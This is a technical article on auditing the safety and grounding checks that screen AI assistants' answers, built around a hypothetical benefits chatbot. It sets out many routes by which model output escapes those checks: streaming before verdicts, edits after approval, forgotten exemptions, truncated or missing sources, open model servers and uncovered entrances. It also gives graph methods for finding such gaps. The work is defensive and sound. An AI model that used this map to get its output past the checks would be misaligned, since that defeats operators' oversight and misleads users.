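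In Microsoft's own example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model begins to supply them. The filter eventually flags positions 65 to 1,056 in the conversation as containing protected material. Azure issues such verdicts only for text it has already sent, so the application had received nearly 1,000 characters before the warning arrived.

A typical answer from the benefits assistant might run to 300 characters. In this mode, an employee could read all of it before the filter returned any verdict. Microsoft tells developers who choose the mode to build a way to remove text from the screen. Every client, whether a web page or a phone app, then needs code to carry out this last step of enforcement. A partner firm's software might store the text or pass it on before the verdict arrives.

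Microsoft (2023) first offered this option only to trusted customers who had applied and been approved. Any customer with permission to change the filter settings can now switch it on. Microsoft recommends the synchronous default for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing. Amazon Bedrock has the same two modes, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) also describes the synchronous one as the default.

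This cause is hard to see in the checker's records, because the checker examined every answer and may have judged them all correctly. An auditor needs both the time of the verdict and the time the first character left the system. If text regularly leaves before the verdict, the check is only monitoring. A more visible sign may be user reports of answers that appear and then vanish.

### Content changes after the check

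Programmers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks that something is acceptable, then uses it a moment later, assuming it hasn't changed. In the classic version, an attacker swaps one file for another between the two steps. An AI application can have this problem without an attacker, because its developers often add steps that rewrite an answer after the check, as with the phone app that shortened answers for notifications.

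Suppose the benefits company decides to check its digest properly. A job stores the draft in a database under the number 812, and the checker reads the draft and records that number 812 has passed. An hour later, a colleague in the benefits team corrects a name and simplifies a sentence about carry-over. The job that sends the email looks up number 812, finds the pass and sends the new text. Each part of the system works as its developer intended, but the company attached the verdict to the number, which stayed the same, rather than to the words.

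Templates can also cause checks to be skipped. A checker might approve "You can carry over [limit] days" before another program fills in the limit from a staff database. If the database has the wrong limit, the answer will be wrong too, and the checker never had a figure to compare with the policy.

GitHub's required checks avoid this problem because each saved version of the code, called a commit, needs its own results. A developer who edits one line after the tests pass has to run them again. However, GitHub can still accept a test that was skipped.

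An object can change after a check approves it. Kubernetes deals with this by running all the admission webhooks that can alter a request, for example by adding a missing setting, before those that can only accept or reject it. A policy check in the first group may still approve an object that another webhook then changes, whereas one in the second group examines the version that Kubernetes will store. Cai recommends making sure that a check examines the object's final state.

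An auditor can look for this fault by tracing what happens to an approved answer between the verdict and the release point. Any translation, shortening, formatting or manual editing on that path is a warning sign. So is a database that stores approval as a yes or no beside the text, without recording which wording the checker saw. If the database also stores times, some rows may show an edit made after approval.

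### Someone exempted a route and forgot it

Some bypasses begin as sensible exceptions. A team running a load test doesn't want to pay for thousands of calls to the checker, so it exempts the test account. Support staff need to see the model's raw answer to investigate a complaint, so the console gets a "skip check" option. When the test ends or the complaint is resolved, nobody is responsible for removing the exception. Nothing appears broken, but if the company later lends the test account to a partner for a trial, the partner receives unchecked answers.

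Product documentation shows how such exceptions start. In Kubernetes, the components that keep the system running are in an area called kube-system. Cisco warns that a webhook that examines requests in this area can bring the whole system down, because one failed request may prevent those components from starting. It advises operators to exclude the area from the webhook unless they have a very good reason not to, and Cai also recommends leaving it alone.

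That is sound advice for Kubernetes' own components, but the exclusion covers the whole namespace, so it also exempts anything installed there later. If an engineer installs a monitoring tool in kube-system because it seems to belong there, the company's policies won't apply to it.

An exception can also come from a supplier. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* lists content filters and other protections that apply to all the OpenAI models Microsoft offers except Whisper, which turns speech into text. If a company uses Whisper to transcribe a call and another model to answer the caller, the default protections still cover the answer. But if the company later starts publishing the transcripts, it will be releasing text that the default policies never covered, even though the exception has not changed.

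The usual sign is an exemption without a named owner, a reason or an end date. An auditor should also compare the breadth of each exemption with its original purpose. For example, a rule may exempt every account whose name begins with "test" when only one test account needed to skip the check, and only for a week. The people who set up the exemption, if they still work there, are often the best source on its original purpose.

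### The standard weakness classes

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, assigns numbers to types of software fault. Advisories and scanning tools use these numbers, so an auditor can use them to search a company's past findings. Three classes are closest to the idea of a bypass:

- CWE-288, authentication bypass using an alternate path or channel, applies when a product requires a login but has another way in that doesn't.
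- CWE-424, improper protection of alternate path, applies when a product fails to protect every path to a restricted function or resource. The missing protection need not be a login.
- CWE-638, not using complete mediation, applies when a product doesn't check access every time someone uses a resource. This is the failure of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle.

All three describe access to something, while a validation gate controls what is released. They fit a gate if the release point is treated as the protected resource and a passing verdict as permission. The seven causes then correspond to them roughly as follows, though the catalogue has a more exact class for some causes.

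| Cause | Closest of the three | More exact class |
|---|---|---|
| A second entrance lacks the check | CWE-288 for a login, CWE-424 for other checks | None needed |
| The check and the router read an address differently | CWE-424 | CWE-178, improper handling of case sensitivity |
| The caller can influence whether the check runs | CWE-424 | CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision |
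| No verdict counts as a pass | CWE-638 | CWE-636, not failing securely |
| The verdict arrives after release | CWE-638 | None close |
| Content changes after the check | CWE-638 | CWE-367, time-of-check to time-of-use |
| Someone exempted a route and forgot it | CWE-424 | None close |

The people who label flaws don't always choose these classes. NVD's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the Next.js flaw under CWE-285, improper authorization. INCIBE lists the second Flowise flaw under CWE-287, a general authentication class. A search limited to the three closest classes would miss both, so an auditor should include the broader ones and read the descriptions.

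OWASP's Top 10, a ranking of security risks in web applications, groups many of these classes under broken access control. The 2025 edition ranks that category first, with an average incidence rate of about 3.7% across 40 classes of weakness. An incidence rate is the share of tested applications in which testers found a given weakness, however many times it occurred in each. It does not measure attacks or the harm they did. vuln.today's *Next.js CVE-2025-29927* (2025) places the Next.js flaw under broken access control.

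Because 3.7% is an average over separate classes, the share of applications with at least one of the 40 could be much higher. The category also includes faults that don't involve skipping a check, such as a permission rule that runs every time but lets customers open one another's records. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely an AI deployment is to have a route around its gate.

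## What a grounding check does not see

Unlike a filter for abusive language, which needs only the answer, a grounding check also needs the source passages and, in some products, the question. The operator's code has to collect and submit these. If it submits the wrong passages, or only part of the answer, the checker may still return a pass, and the logs will show that the check ran.

The checker can also make mistakes when it has everything it needs. To tell the two problems apart, an owner can look at exactly what the checker received and ask whether a perfect checker would have rejected it. If so, the checker made an error that a better one might have caught. If a perfect checker would have passed it, or would have had nothing to judge, the fault lies in what the system submitted or in what it did with the answer afterwards.

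### What three products require

AWS, Microsoft and Google each offer a grounding check that an application can call, but they ask for different things. The check in Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS, needs a source, a question and an answer. Microsoft's check is part of a service called Azure AI Content Safety. It requires an answer and its sources, but Microsoft lists the question as optional, and the check treats the text as a summary unless the application specifies otherwise. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes an API that takes an answer and a set of "facts" to compare it with, and has no field for the question. (RAG is the usual abbreviation of retrieval-augmented generation.)

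| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure AI Content Safety | Google check grounding API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest answer | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters (older figure) | 4,096 tokens |
| Most source text | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters (older figure) | 200 facts of 10,000 characters each |
| Longest question | 1,000 characters | 7,500 characters (older figure) | Takes no question |
| Supported uses | Summaries, paraphrases and question answering; conversation in the Standard tier only | Summaries and question answering | Any piece of text |
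| Languages | English, French and Spanish in the Classic tier; those of AWS's Standard content filters in the Standard tier | English | The guide names none |
| If an input is missing | An error if the application supplies only the source or only the question | Works without a question; the answer and sources are compulsory | The guide does not say |

Google counts each word and each full stop as a token. The Azure lengths come from *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, an older Microsoft overview. Microsoft's more recent *Groundedness detection* states only that the maximum varies by mode. The Bedrock error appears in MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, a guide to gateway software that can call AWS's check.

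An application can use a grounding check in unsupported ways without getting an error. In Bedrock, only the Standard tier supports conversational answers, but a guardrail defaults to Classic. Each update also replaces the whole configuration, so if someone changes a threshold on a chat assistant's guardrail and leaves out the tier, AWS returns it to Classic. Azure's check supports only English but accepts text in other languages, so a pass on a Polish answer may be less reliable than a pass on an English one.

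### No passages, or the wrong ones

Suppose the search service times out, or an employee asks about something the benefits documents don't cover. The handler has no passages, but the model may still answer from what it learned in training. A developer may have set the handler to skip the check whenever the list of passages is empty, because the checker returned errors when it had nothing to compare the answer with. The handler then releases answers that no passage supports.

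Ready-made software can behave the same way. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* scores an answer for grounding only when a source is available. LangChain, a popular library for building language-model applications, has a wrapper for Google's API that takes its documents from an optional setting, which defaults to none. The content filter built into Azure's OpenAI models can check groundedness only against text that the application has tagged as a document in the prompt. If a handler pastes in the passages without the tags, the model can read them but the filter has no documents to compare the answer with.

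In Bedrock's records, an answer that the grounding check never scored can look like one that passed. By default, the response includes only content that failed a check, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026). A well-grounded answer comes back with no grounding score and the action "NONE", meaning that the guardrail did not intervene. An owner can tell the two cases apart by requesting the full output, which includes the scores of answers that passed. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* also lists a usage counter for grounding, which should be above zero if the check ran.

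When the handler does send passages, they may be the wrong ones. If an employee in Chicago asks about leave and the search returns the policy for the company's Irish office, the model will probably copy the Irish figure, and the checker will compare the answer with the same policy and approve it. Even a perfect checker would approve it, because it only checks whether the answer follows from the source.

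Giving the checker the wrong passages can also make it reject good answers. MuleSoft's sample configuration for Azure submits only the first document in the request, so the checker may reject a correct answer that relies on the third document. Users are likely to complain, so the company will probably find out.

Nobody complains when the source contains too much, but a single bad passage can support a bad answer because Bedrock combines everything the application marks as a source and evaluates it together. The model may have written the bad passage itself. In some systems, one model call condenses the retrieved documents into notes and another writes the answer from them. If the handler submits the notes as the source, the checker will approve an answer that repeats the first call's mistakes.

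### Follow-up questions

An employee asks the benefits assistant whether she can carry over five days of leave, and it replies that she can. She then asks, "And I don't need to ask anyone first?" The assistant answers, "That's right." This is false because she needs her manager's approval, but the reply alone contains no claim that a checker could look up in the policy. Google's API would receive only the reply. It also marks some sentences, such as "Here is what I found", as not needing a check, and might treat this one the same way. Bedrock's check would also receive the latest question, but that question doesn't mention leave.

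A developer might try to solve this by submitting the whole conversation. Bedrock limits the question to 1,000 characters, so a long conversation has to go in as part of the source. Caylent's *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a test of this arrangement on a legal services firm's chatbot, with every message passed as the source, including intermediate tool results. Caylent found that the check worked well on short, isolated questions but often gave low scores to well-grounded answers in longer conversations. The consultancy published no figures, and it used the test to recommend custom scoring, which it can build for clients. AWS now has a tier meant for conversation, so current results may be better.

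Low scores for good answers are also a problem, because an owner may respond by lowering the threshold or exempting long chats. Using the whole conversation as the source can also let bad answers pass. If the assistant wrongly said at the start that ten days carry over, the source will support every later answer that repeats the mistake.

A model could also rewrite the exchange as a sentence that makes sense on its own, such as "You do not need your manager's approval to carry over leave." A grounding check can compare that sentence with the policy and reject it. But the sentence is another model's interpretation of "That's right", so a pass would apply to what the employee reads only if the assistant showed her the rewritten sentence.

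### Text that never reaches the checker

Bedrock's check accepts answers of up to 5,000 characters. If the assistant writes 6,200, the handler could split the answer and check both parts, or hold it. The easiest fix for a developer is to check only the first 5,000 characters but show the employee the whole answer. Nearly a fifth of the answer then goes out unchecked, and the exceptions and conditions are often at the end.

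AWS reports how many characters a guardrail examined out of the total, but it can only count text that the application submitted. If the handler cuts an answer before submitting it, the report could still show full coverage. Comparing the number of characters examined with the length of the answer the employee received would reveal the difference. The handler may also be cutting answers unnecessarily. An earlier Google Cloud reference page gave the maximum answer length as 1,024 characters, and a handler written to that limit may still be cutting answers that Google's check would now accept whole.

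An earlier version of Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* stated that Azure's check returns an error if the input is too long, but for a time a preview version of the check failed without one. *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (J C, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a test in which the check flagged ungrounded text of 750 characters but reported nothing ungrounded at 751. It returned an error only above the documented limit of 7,500 characters. A support moderator confirmed the bug ten days later but could not say when Microsoft would fix it. For anyone who relied on that version, the check could have passed unsupported answers longer than about 120 words.

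Besides length, the format of a reply can keep content from reaching the checker. Many assistants produce more than a block of text, and a handler may submit only the message. If an employee asks for leave entitlements by length of service, the model might write "Here are the figures you asked for" and supply the table as separate data for the web page to draw. The checker receives only that sentence, and the figures reach the employee unchecked. The same can happen with a spreadsheet that the assistant attaches to its reply.

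A tool call, in which the model instructs other software to do something, can also contain a mistake that the message doesn't. If the assistant can file leave requests, its message may give the right number of days, "I've requested five days", while the tool call requests fifteen. A check on the message would pass, and the wrong request would still take effect.

Streaming can also affect whether a grounding check runs at all, apart from the problem of late verdicts. MuleSoft's gateway passes streamed answers through without checking them. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed the groundedness filter built into Azure's models as available only for streamed answers. A developer who turned on streaming to make a page feel faster could therefore have turned off MuleSoft's check, or turned on Azure's, without knowing it.

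### Answers that outlive their sources

A grounding check cannot detect that a source document is obsolete. When a company changes a policy, a stored answer that passed under the old policy keeps its pass, and running the check again may not help. If the company stored the source passages with the answer, the old passages still support it and it passes again. The error appears only when someone compares the answer with the current policy. A new answer has the same problem if the search index still holds the old policy. The operator is therefore responsible for keeping the sources accurate and up to date, as Microsoft advises its customers to do.

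Correcting an answer can remove the date from an old figure. Azure's check has an optional feature, in preview, that corrects unsupported text. In one of Microsoft's examples, the source gives an interest rate of 4.5% "as of July 2024", the answer gives 5%, and the feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected figure matches the source, but a customer who reads it two years later has no sign that it is old. An application that releases such a correction also releases wording the checker did not judge.

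### From 18 weeks to 18 months

A translation or an email template, like the phone app's shortened notification, can drop a condition from an answer that has already passed the check. Suppose the benefits company adds a button to web chat that has a second model summarize the answer in one line and emails the summary to the employee. An employee asks about parental leave and presses the button.

| Stage | Text | Did the grounding check examine it? |
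|---|---|---|
| Policy passage | "Employees may take up to 18 weeks of paid parental leave after one year of service." | Yes, as the source |
| Answer in web chat | "You can take up to 18 weeks of paid parental leave once you have worked here for a year." | Yes, and it passed with a score of 0.96 |
| Email | "Paid parental leave: up to 18 months, after one year." | No |

The checker's result for the chat answer was correct, and the handler applied it. The second model then changed one word, so the employee now has an email from her company offering about 60 weeks more leave than the policy allows.

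Reviewing the checker's records would not reveal this, because they contain a correct answer and a correct verdict. Comparing the email with the chat answer character by character would show that the company sent text it had not checked. But every summary differs from its original, so that comparison can't separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

The company could catch the false statement by running its existing grounding check with the email as the answer and the policy passage as the source. "18 months" should score badly against "18 weeks". A simpler program that compared only the numbers would miss the error, because 18 appears in both.

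Comparing the email's meaning with the chat answer, which has already passed, would work here only because the chat answer was right. If the checker had wrongly approved that answer, an email that summarized it faithfully would repeat the mistake and pass.

### What benchmark scores measure

Benchmarks for grounding checkers measure the checker's own errors. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Its metric is balanced accuracy:

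balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model used as a checker, averaged 77.6%, compared with the 50% that a checker would score by approving everything. Its results ranged from 60.2% on a dataset of expert questions to 90.0% on one about chains of reasoning. The average doesn't show whether a checker more often accepts unsupported claims or rejects supported ones. For example, a checker that accepted 95% of supported claims but caught only 60.2% of unsupported ones would also score 77.6%.

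*Deepchecks* (2026), a vendor's test of its own checker, uses ROC-AUC instead. ROC-AUC is the chance that the checker scores a randomly chosen grounded answer higher than a randomly chosen ungrounded one, so guessing would score 0.5. The vendor's checker scored 0.86 on a sample from a benchmark called TRUE, and a rival method scored 0.65. Because ROC-AUC covers all thresholds, an owner can't use it to work out how many ungrounded answers would pass at a threshold of 0.7.

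The detector in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) made both kinds of error. It missed 203 answers that human reviewers had marked as containing hallucinations, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged had no such mark.

These results are much weaker than the 98% catch rate assumed in the earlier calculations. If the benefits company's checker missed 22% of unsupported answers, about 213 of every 970 would get past it, compared with the 30 that escape through the digest. Improving the checker could then prevent more harm from ordinary mistakes than closing the digest would, although closing the digest may still be cheaper.

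A benchmark can't measure the gaps in a deployment because it supplies each answer together with the source to judge it by. RAGTruth, one of the eleven datasets, is typical. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes the RAGTruth test set as 2,700 responses, split evenly among question answering, summaries and text written from data. Reviewers marked any part of a response that conflicted with the source provided or had no basis in it. The test doesn't cover retrieving the right document, fitting the answer within a product's limit or emailing a summary of it afterwards. The checker in the parental-leave example would be scored as correct on such a test for approving "18 weeks".

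## Finding every route and searching for those that miss the check

To find the bypass routes in a deployment, its owner writes down what the gate should guarantee, lists every route by which content can leave, and then searches the list for routes that miss the check. A computer can do the search almost instantly. Making the list takes much longer and matters more, because the search can't find a route that isn't on the list.

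### The claim to test

The benefits company might start with the claim that no benefits answer reaches an employee without a passing grounding verdict on that text. Everyone can agree beforehand that an auditor would disprove this by producing one answer that an employee received and showing that those exact words had no passing verdict. The same evidence would not disprove a looser claim, such as "we check our answers for grounding".

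This wording makes it clear that an answer violates the claim if it went out while the checker was down, if someone edited it after the check, or if the employee could start reading it before the checker returned its verdict.

"Employee" is too narrow, however, because the partner API sends answers to an outside firm. The company could release unchecked answers to that firm without breaking its claim. Changing "an employee" to "anyone" fixes this and also covers support staff who turn on "skip check" in the console. If the company wants them to see raw answers while they investigate complaints, it can write that exception into the claim and name the people who may use it.

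The company should also specify the check, its thresholds and the documents it uses. Otherwise the claim could remain true even if someone lowered the grounding threshold to zero. If the assistant can also file leave requests, those need a separate claim, because they take effect even if nobody reads any text.

### Working back from the release points

The benefits assistant releases answers in three places in its code. One function returns replies to the web page, the phone app, the partner's software and the staff console. Another sends the digest to the mail server. The old mobile API has its own reply function.

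For each release point, the auditor finds the code that can call it, then the code that can call that code, and so on back to an entrance, where a person, a timer or another firm's program starts the request. To work forwards, the auditor would need to know every entrance at the start, and the forgotten ones are the most likely to lack a check. Release points are usually easier to find than entrances, because text can't leave without something like a web server or a mail server to send it.

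An auditor tracing calls through the code can lose a route where one program stores text and another picks it up. Suppose the digest job saved its draft in a database and a separate mailing program sent whatever it found there. No call in the code would connect the two, so the auditor would have to find out which programs can write to that database. The same applies to shared folders and message queues. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the standards institute NIST, takes a similarly broad view and counts any communication between systems as involving an API, even a plain data file sent by file transfer.

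According to Chandramouli and Butcher, most organisations have gaps in their lists of APIs, including those that otherwise keep good inventories. Many teams build APIs independently, and companies inherit others through mergers. Developers also create "shadow" APIs for debugging or testing, often without documentation or security review. "Zombie" APIs, such as the assistant's old mobile API, keep running after they are replaced, because some callers haven't switched or because the team responsible no longer exists.

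The digest resembles another of their examples, a nightly job that handles many people's data. No user is logged in when it runs, so applications have to make an exception for it, and every exception is another chance to get a permission wrong. They also point out that internal programs often call an API without going through a gateway, so an auditor who copies the list of routes from the company's gateway will miss some internal ones.

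*Improper Inventory Management*, an entry in OWASP's 2023 list of API risks, lists questions for owners to ask about each machine that hosts an API, such as whether it runs in production or testing, who should have network access to it, and which version it runs. If nobody can answer, the company has what OWASP calls a "documentation blindspot". In one of OWASP's scenarios, a social network limits repeated requests with a component in front of its official API, but a beta host runs the same API without that component. Test and staging copies of the benefits assistant therefore belong on the list of routes if employees can reach them.

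### Comparing the sources

Every answer must come from a model, so the auditor can also start from the models and list everything that can call them. No single record contains all of these callers.

Searching the code for calls to the model or to a release function can find options such as "skip check", which may leave no trace elsewhere until someone uses them. The search misses programs whose code is in an archive, in a supplier's product or on a developer's laptop. The code in the main repository may also differ from the running version.

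**API specifications** formally describe an API's addresses and inputs. They cover what the company intends to offer, so they leave out scheduled jobs and most debugging tools. A team that launches a new version may also delete the old version's description while the old service keeps running.

Traffic logs include addresses that people use but nobody documented. They miss the old mobile API, because nobody calls it, and the route for an annual benefits statement if they only go back a month. If the gateway writes the logs, they also miss every request that goes around the gateway.

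**Cloud permissions** determine which accounts may call a model, whether or not they ever have. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automatic check of these permissions for Amazon Bedrock. The check flags any policy that allows model calls without requiring a guardrail, including policies that allow every Bedrock action or every AWS action. A program unrelated to AI may have a policy that broad. A policy can also pass the check when the guardrail it requires has no grounding filter or has one set to NONE.

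**Network records.** Connection logs and firewall rules can reveal an unlisted machine that contacts a model provider. They don't show what the machine does with the answers, and several programs may share one outgoing address.

The auditor should find every key or account that can call the model, and ask who can read it and which programs use it. A developer who copies the shared handler's key into a test script gives the script the same access, and the provider's records will attribute the script's calls to the handler. Comparing the provider's call count with the handler's can expose this. If the provider billed 41,000 calls to the key in a month and the handler recorded 40,200, something else may have made the other 800, although retries could explain some of them.

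For the benefits assistant, four of these sources might give the following results.

| Entrance | Main code repository | API specifications | Last month's request logs | Accounts allowed to call the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Found | Missing | Found | Found, as the shared handler |
| Current mobile API | Found | Found | Found | Found, as the shared handler |
| Partner API | Found | Found | Found | Found, as the shared handler |
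| Staff console | Found | Missing | Found | Found, as the shared handler |
| Nightly email digest | Missing, because another team keeps the code | Missing | Missing, because no request starts it | Found, under its own account |
| Old mobile API | Missing, because the code is in an archive | Missing | Missing | Found, under its own account |

Here only the list of accounts leads to the two entrances that never run the check. But that list shows the other four as a single caller and omits the console's "skip check" option, which the auditor would find in the code. An entrance that appears in only one source deserves attention first, and the overlap between sources also helps estimate how many routes are still unfound.

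Published counts can be wrong too. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system that checks AI agents' tool calls. It replaced an earlier claim of 123 fully covered paths with a recount of 59, six of which reached resources unchecked.

### Model servers that need no credential

A search for credentials misses model servers that don't require any. Ollama, a free program for running language models on your own machine, has no built-in login. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal installation accepts requests only from the same machine. But the standard command for running it in Docker, a popular tool for packaging software, makes it listen on every network connection the machine has, and many tutorials tell users to change the normal installation to do the same. Unless a firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can then send prompts to the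 model and read its replies.

A developer at the benefits company might set up such a server to try out a cheaper model, connect it to a copy of the benefits documents, and then forget about the server. It would be both an entrance and a release point, with no check between them.

Xu and colleagues measured how common open servers are by scanning the public internet every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, and obtained data for 362 of the 365 days. They tried every address in IPv4, the older but still widely used internet address system, on port 11434, Ollama's default. They counted an address if it returned the reply they expected from Ollama.

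SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a separate project in which that security research group and Censys, a company that scans the internet, collected observations over 293 days. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes a September 2025 snapshot that covered all 65,535 ports. The two reports' totals differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Measurement | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
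| SentinelLABS | Hosts seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses seen at least once in a year | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses that responded on the last day | 16,059 |
| Censys | Hosts in one snapshot | about 21,100 |
| Censys | The same, without suspected decoys | about 10,600 |
| Censys | Hosts whose model answered a question | about 1,500 |

The two largest totals include every server that appeared at any time. Xu and colleagues saw 26.4% of their addresses on only one day, and a machine that changes its address counts more than once. Their daily average was 13,254. Censys noticed that many Amazon hosts in its snapshot ran dozens of unrelated services, which suggested that they were honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers). Excluding hosts with more than 45 services halved the total. Censys then sent two harmless questions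 to the models on the remaining hosts, and about one host in seven answered at least one of them. Some of the others may have timed out.

None of these figures gives the share of companies with an open server, and none of the researchers examined whether a server bypassed a gate. The methods are still useful to an owner scanning their company's network. Over a quarter of the Ollama servers Censys found were not on the default port, so a scan of port 11434 alone would have missed them. A single scan would miss servers that run only now and then. The company should also scan from inside its network, because employees may be able to reach a server that outsiders can't.

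Operators seldom upgrade open servers in place. For five known flaws in Ollama, Xu and colleagues found that between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version were later upgraded to a fixed one. The mix of versions improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared running different software.

### Searching the list as a graph

Once the auditor has a list of routes, searching for bypasses is a standard graph problem. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows between them. Each component of the assistant is a node, and an arrow runs from one component to another if the first can call the second and pass on a request or an answer.

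| From | To |
|---|---|
| Web chat | Shared handler |
| Current mobile API | Shared handler |
| Partner API | Shared handler |
| Staff console | Shared handler |
| Staff console | Handler with "skip check" on |
| Shared handler | Grounding check |
| Grounding check | Shared reply function |
| Handler with "skip check" on | Shared reply function |
| Nightly email digest | Email function |
| Old mobile API | Old reply function |

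The handler appears twice in the graph because it behaves differently when "skip check" is on. If it had a single node, with one arrow to the check and another to the reply function, the search would report a bypass from web chat that no web chat user can take. The table is correct only if the handler accepts the option from the console alone. If any caller could set it, the other three entrances would need arrows to the unchecked handler too.

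The graph treats each model call as a step inside its caller instead of giving the model its own node. The handler, the digest and the old API all call the model, so a single model node with arrows back to each caller would create a path from web chat through the model to the digest email, which no request follows.

The arrow leaving the grounding check represents only answers that passed. If any code releases answers regardless of the verdict, the auditor has to draw that route as an arrow that bypasses the check.

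The search deletes the check and looks for release points that are still within reach. It uses breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance from the starting point:

1. Delete the grounding check and every arrow into or out of it.
2. Choose an entrance, mark it as visited and put it in a queue.
3. Take the first component out of the queue and follow each arrow that leaves it. Whenever an arrow leads to a component not yet visited, mark that component, note where the arrow came from and add the component to the end of the queue.
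4. Repeat step 3 until the queue is empty. If the search has marked a release point, the entrance has a bypass, and the notes give the path.
5. Clear the marks and start again from step 2 with the next entrance.

From web chat, the search reaches the shared handler and stops, because the handler's only arrow led to the deleted check. The current mobile API and the partner API give the same result. The search finds three gaps. From the staff console, it also reaches the handler with "skip check" on and continues to the shared reply function. From the digest, it reaches the email function in one step, and from the old mobile API, it reaches that API's own reply function in one step.

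For each entrance, the search visits every component and follows every arrow at most once, so it stays fast for a system with thousands of routes. It reports only one path to each release point, the shortest, which is easy to confirm by hand. Other paths may exist, so the auditor should run the search again after each repair.

#### One component on every path

Compiler writers use a related idea called dominance. In a graph with an added starting node that has an arrow to every entrance, one node dominates another if every path from the start to the second node goes through the first. Complete mediation means that the check dominates every release point. The deletion search tests the same property, because a release point is unreachable without the check exactly when the check dominates it.

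Dominators also show where else a single check could go. Let Dom(n) be the set of nodes that dominate n, counting n itself. The start's only dominator is itself, and every other reachable node satisfies

Dom(n) = {n} ∪ ⋂ Dom(p), taken over all nodes p with an arrow into n

A node's dominators are the node itself and every node that dominates all of its predecessors. The shared reply function has two predecessors. One is the grounding check, whose dominators are the start, the shared handler and the check itself. The other is the unchecked handler, whose dominators are the start, the staff console and the unchecked handler itself. These sets share only the start, so no existing component before the reply function handles everything that reaches that function. If the company removed "skip check", the shared handler and the check would both dominate the reply function.

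Domination doesn't guarantee that the released text is the text the checker saw. The claim to test also requires the two to match, so the auditor needs a second search that follows the arrows from the check to each release point and flags any component that can alter the text. The present graph has no components between the check and the release points. If the company added a model there to shorten answers for phone notifications, the check would still dominate the release point, but the second search would flag the model.

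#### How many checkpoints the company needs

An owner may hope to protect everything with one well-placed check. Menger's theorem, which the mathematician Karl Menger published in 1927, gives the smallest number of checkpoints that could work. Applied to this problem, it states that

the fewest nodes that together block every path from an entrance to a release point = the most such paths that have no node in common

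If three paths have no node in common, one checkpoint can cover at most one of them, so the company needs at least three checkpoints. Less obviously, three are always enough if the graph has no larger set of separate paths.

The benefits assistant has three separate paths. One runs from web chat through the handler and the check to the shared reply function, another from the digest to its email function, and the third from the old API to its reply function. There can't be a fourth separate path because each must end at one of three release points. The company therefore needs three checkpoints, and it can put one at each release point. If it kept the present check where it is, it would need four, because the console's unchecked route would need its own checkpoint.

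The theorem counts the places where the system must enforce a verdict, but all of them can call the same checker. Changing the graph can change the number of these places. Without the old mobile API, for example, the company would need only two checkpoints.

#### A missing arrow

The search misses a fourth gap in the benefits assistant. The shared handler contacts the grounding check through a library (a package of ready-made code) that another team maintains for all the company's network calls. One of the library's settings limits the wait to two seconds. If the checker takes longer, the library returns an empty result instead of an error. The handler holds an answer only when the result is "fail", so it releases the unchecked answer.

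The person who drew the graph read the handler's code, saw a call to the checker and drew the usual arrows, but missed the setting because it was in a different repository. A correct graph would have another arrow from the shared handler to the reply function, for when the checker is slow. With that arrow, the search would report bypasses from web chat, the current mobile API and the partner API. The console would gain a second bypass, which the search might not report until the company had closed the first. The slow-checker gap affects more of the assistant's normal traffic than the other three gaps combined.

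An auditor who isn't sure whether one component can reach another should draw the arrow. If the arrow is wrong, someone can investigate the false alarm and dismiss it, but a missing arrow produces no alarm. For every call to the checker, the auditor should also find out what the code, including any libraries, does after an error, an empty result or a long wait. Slowing the checker down in a test of the running system would expose a fault in how a library handles long waits, without anyone reading the library.

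### How well automated search works

Drawing the graph by hand is practical for six entrances, but a large system may have hundreds. For more than twenty years, researchers have been building tools to find missing checks, mostly permission checks.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, studied the Linux kernel, which uses authorization hooks to check sensitive operations against a security policy. They labelled data as unchecked until it had passed a hook, then used a type checker to report any sensitive operation that received unchecked data. They found some potential vulnerabilities and showed that one was exploitable.

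That approach needs someone to specify which operations require a check. *AutoISES* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) inferred such rules from the code itself. It derived 84 rules from Linux and Xen, a program for running several operating systems on one machine, and used them to find eight vulnerabilities, seven of which the developers confirmed. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) examined the paths to privileged functions in version 4.18.5 of the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code. It reported 36 new errors in permission checks, 14 of which the developers confirmed. One of the main problems was the indirect call, in which a program chooses the function to call while it is running. A tool that can't work out the possible choices leaves arrows out of the graph.

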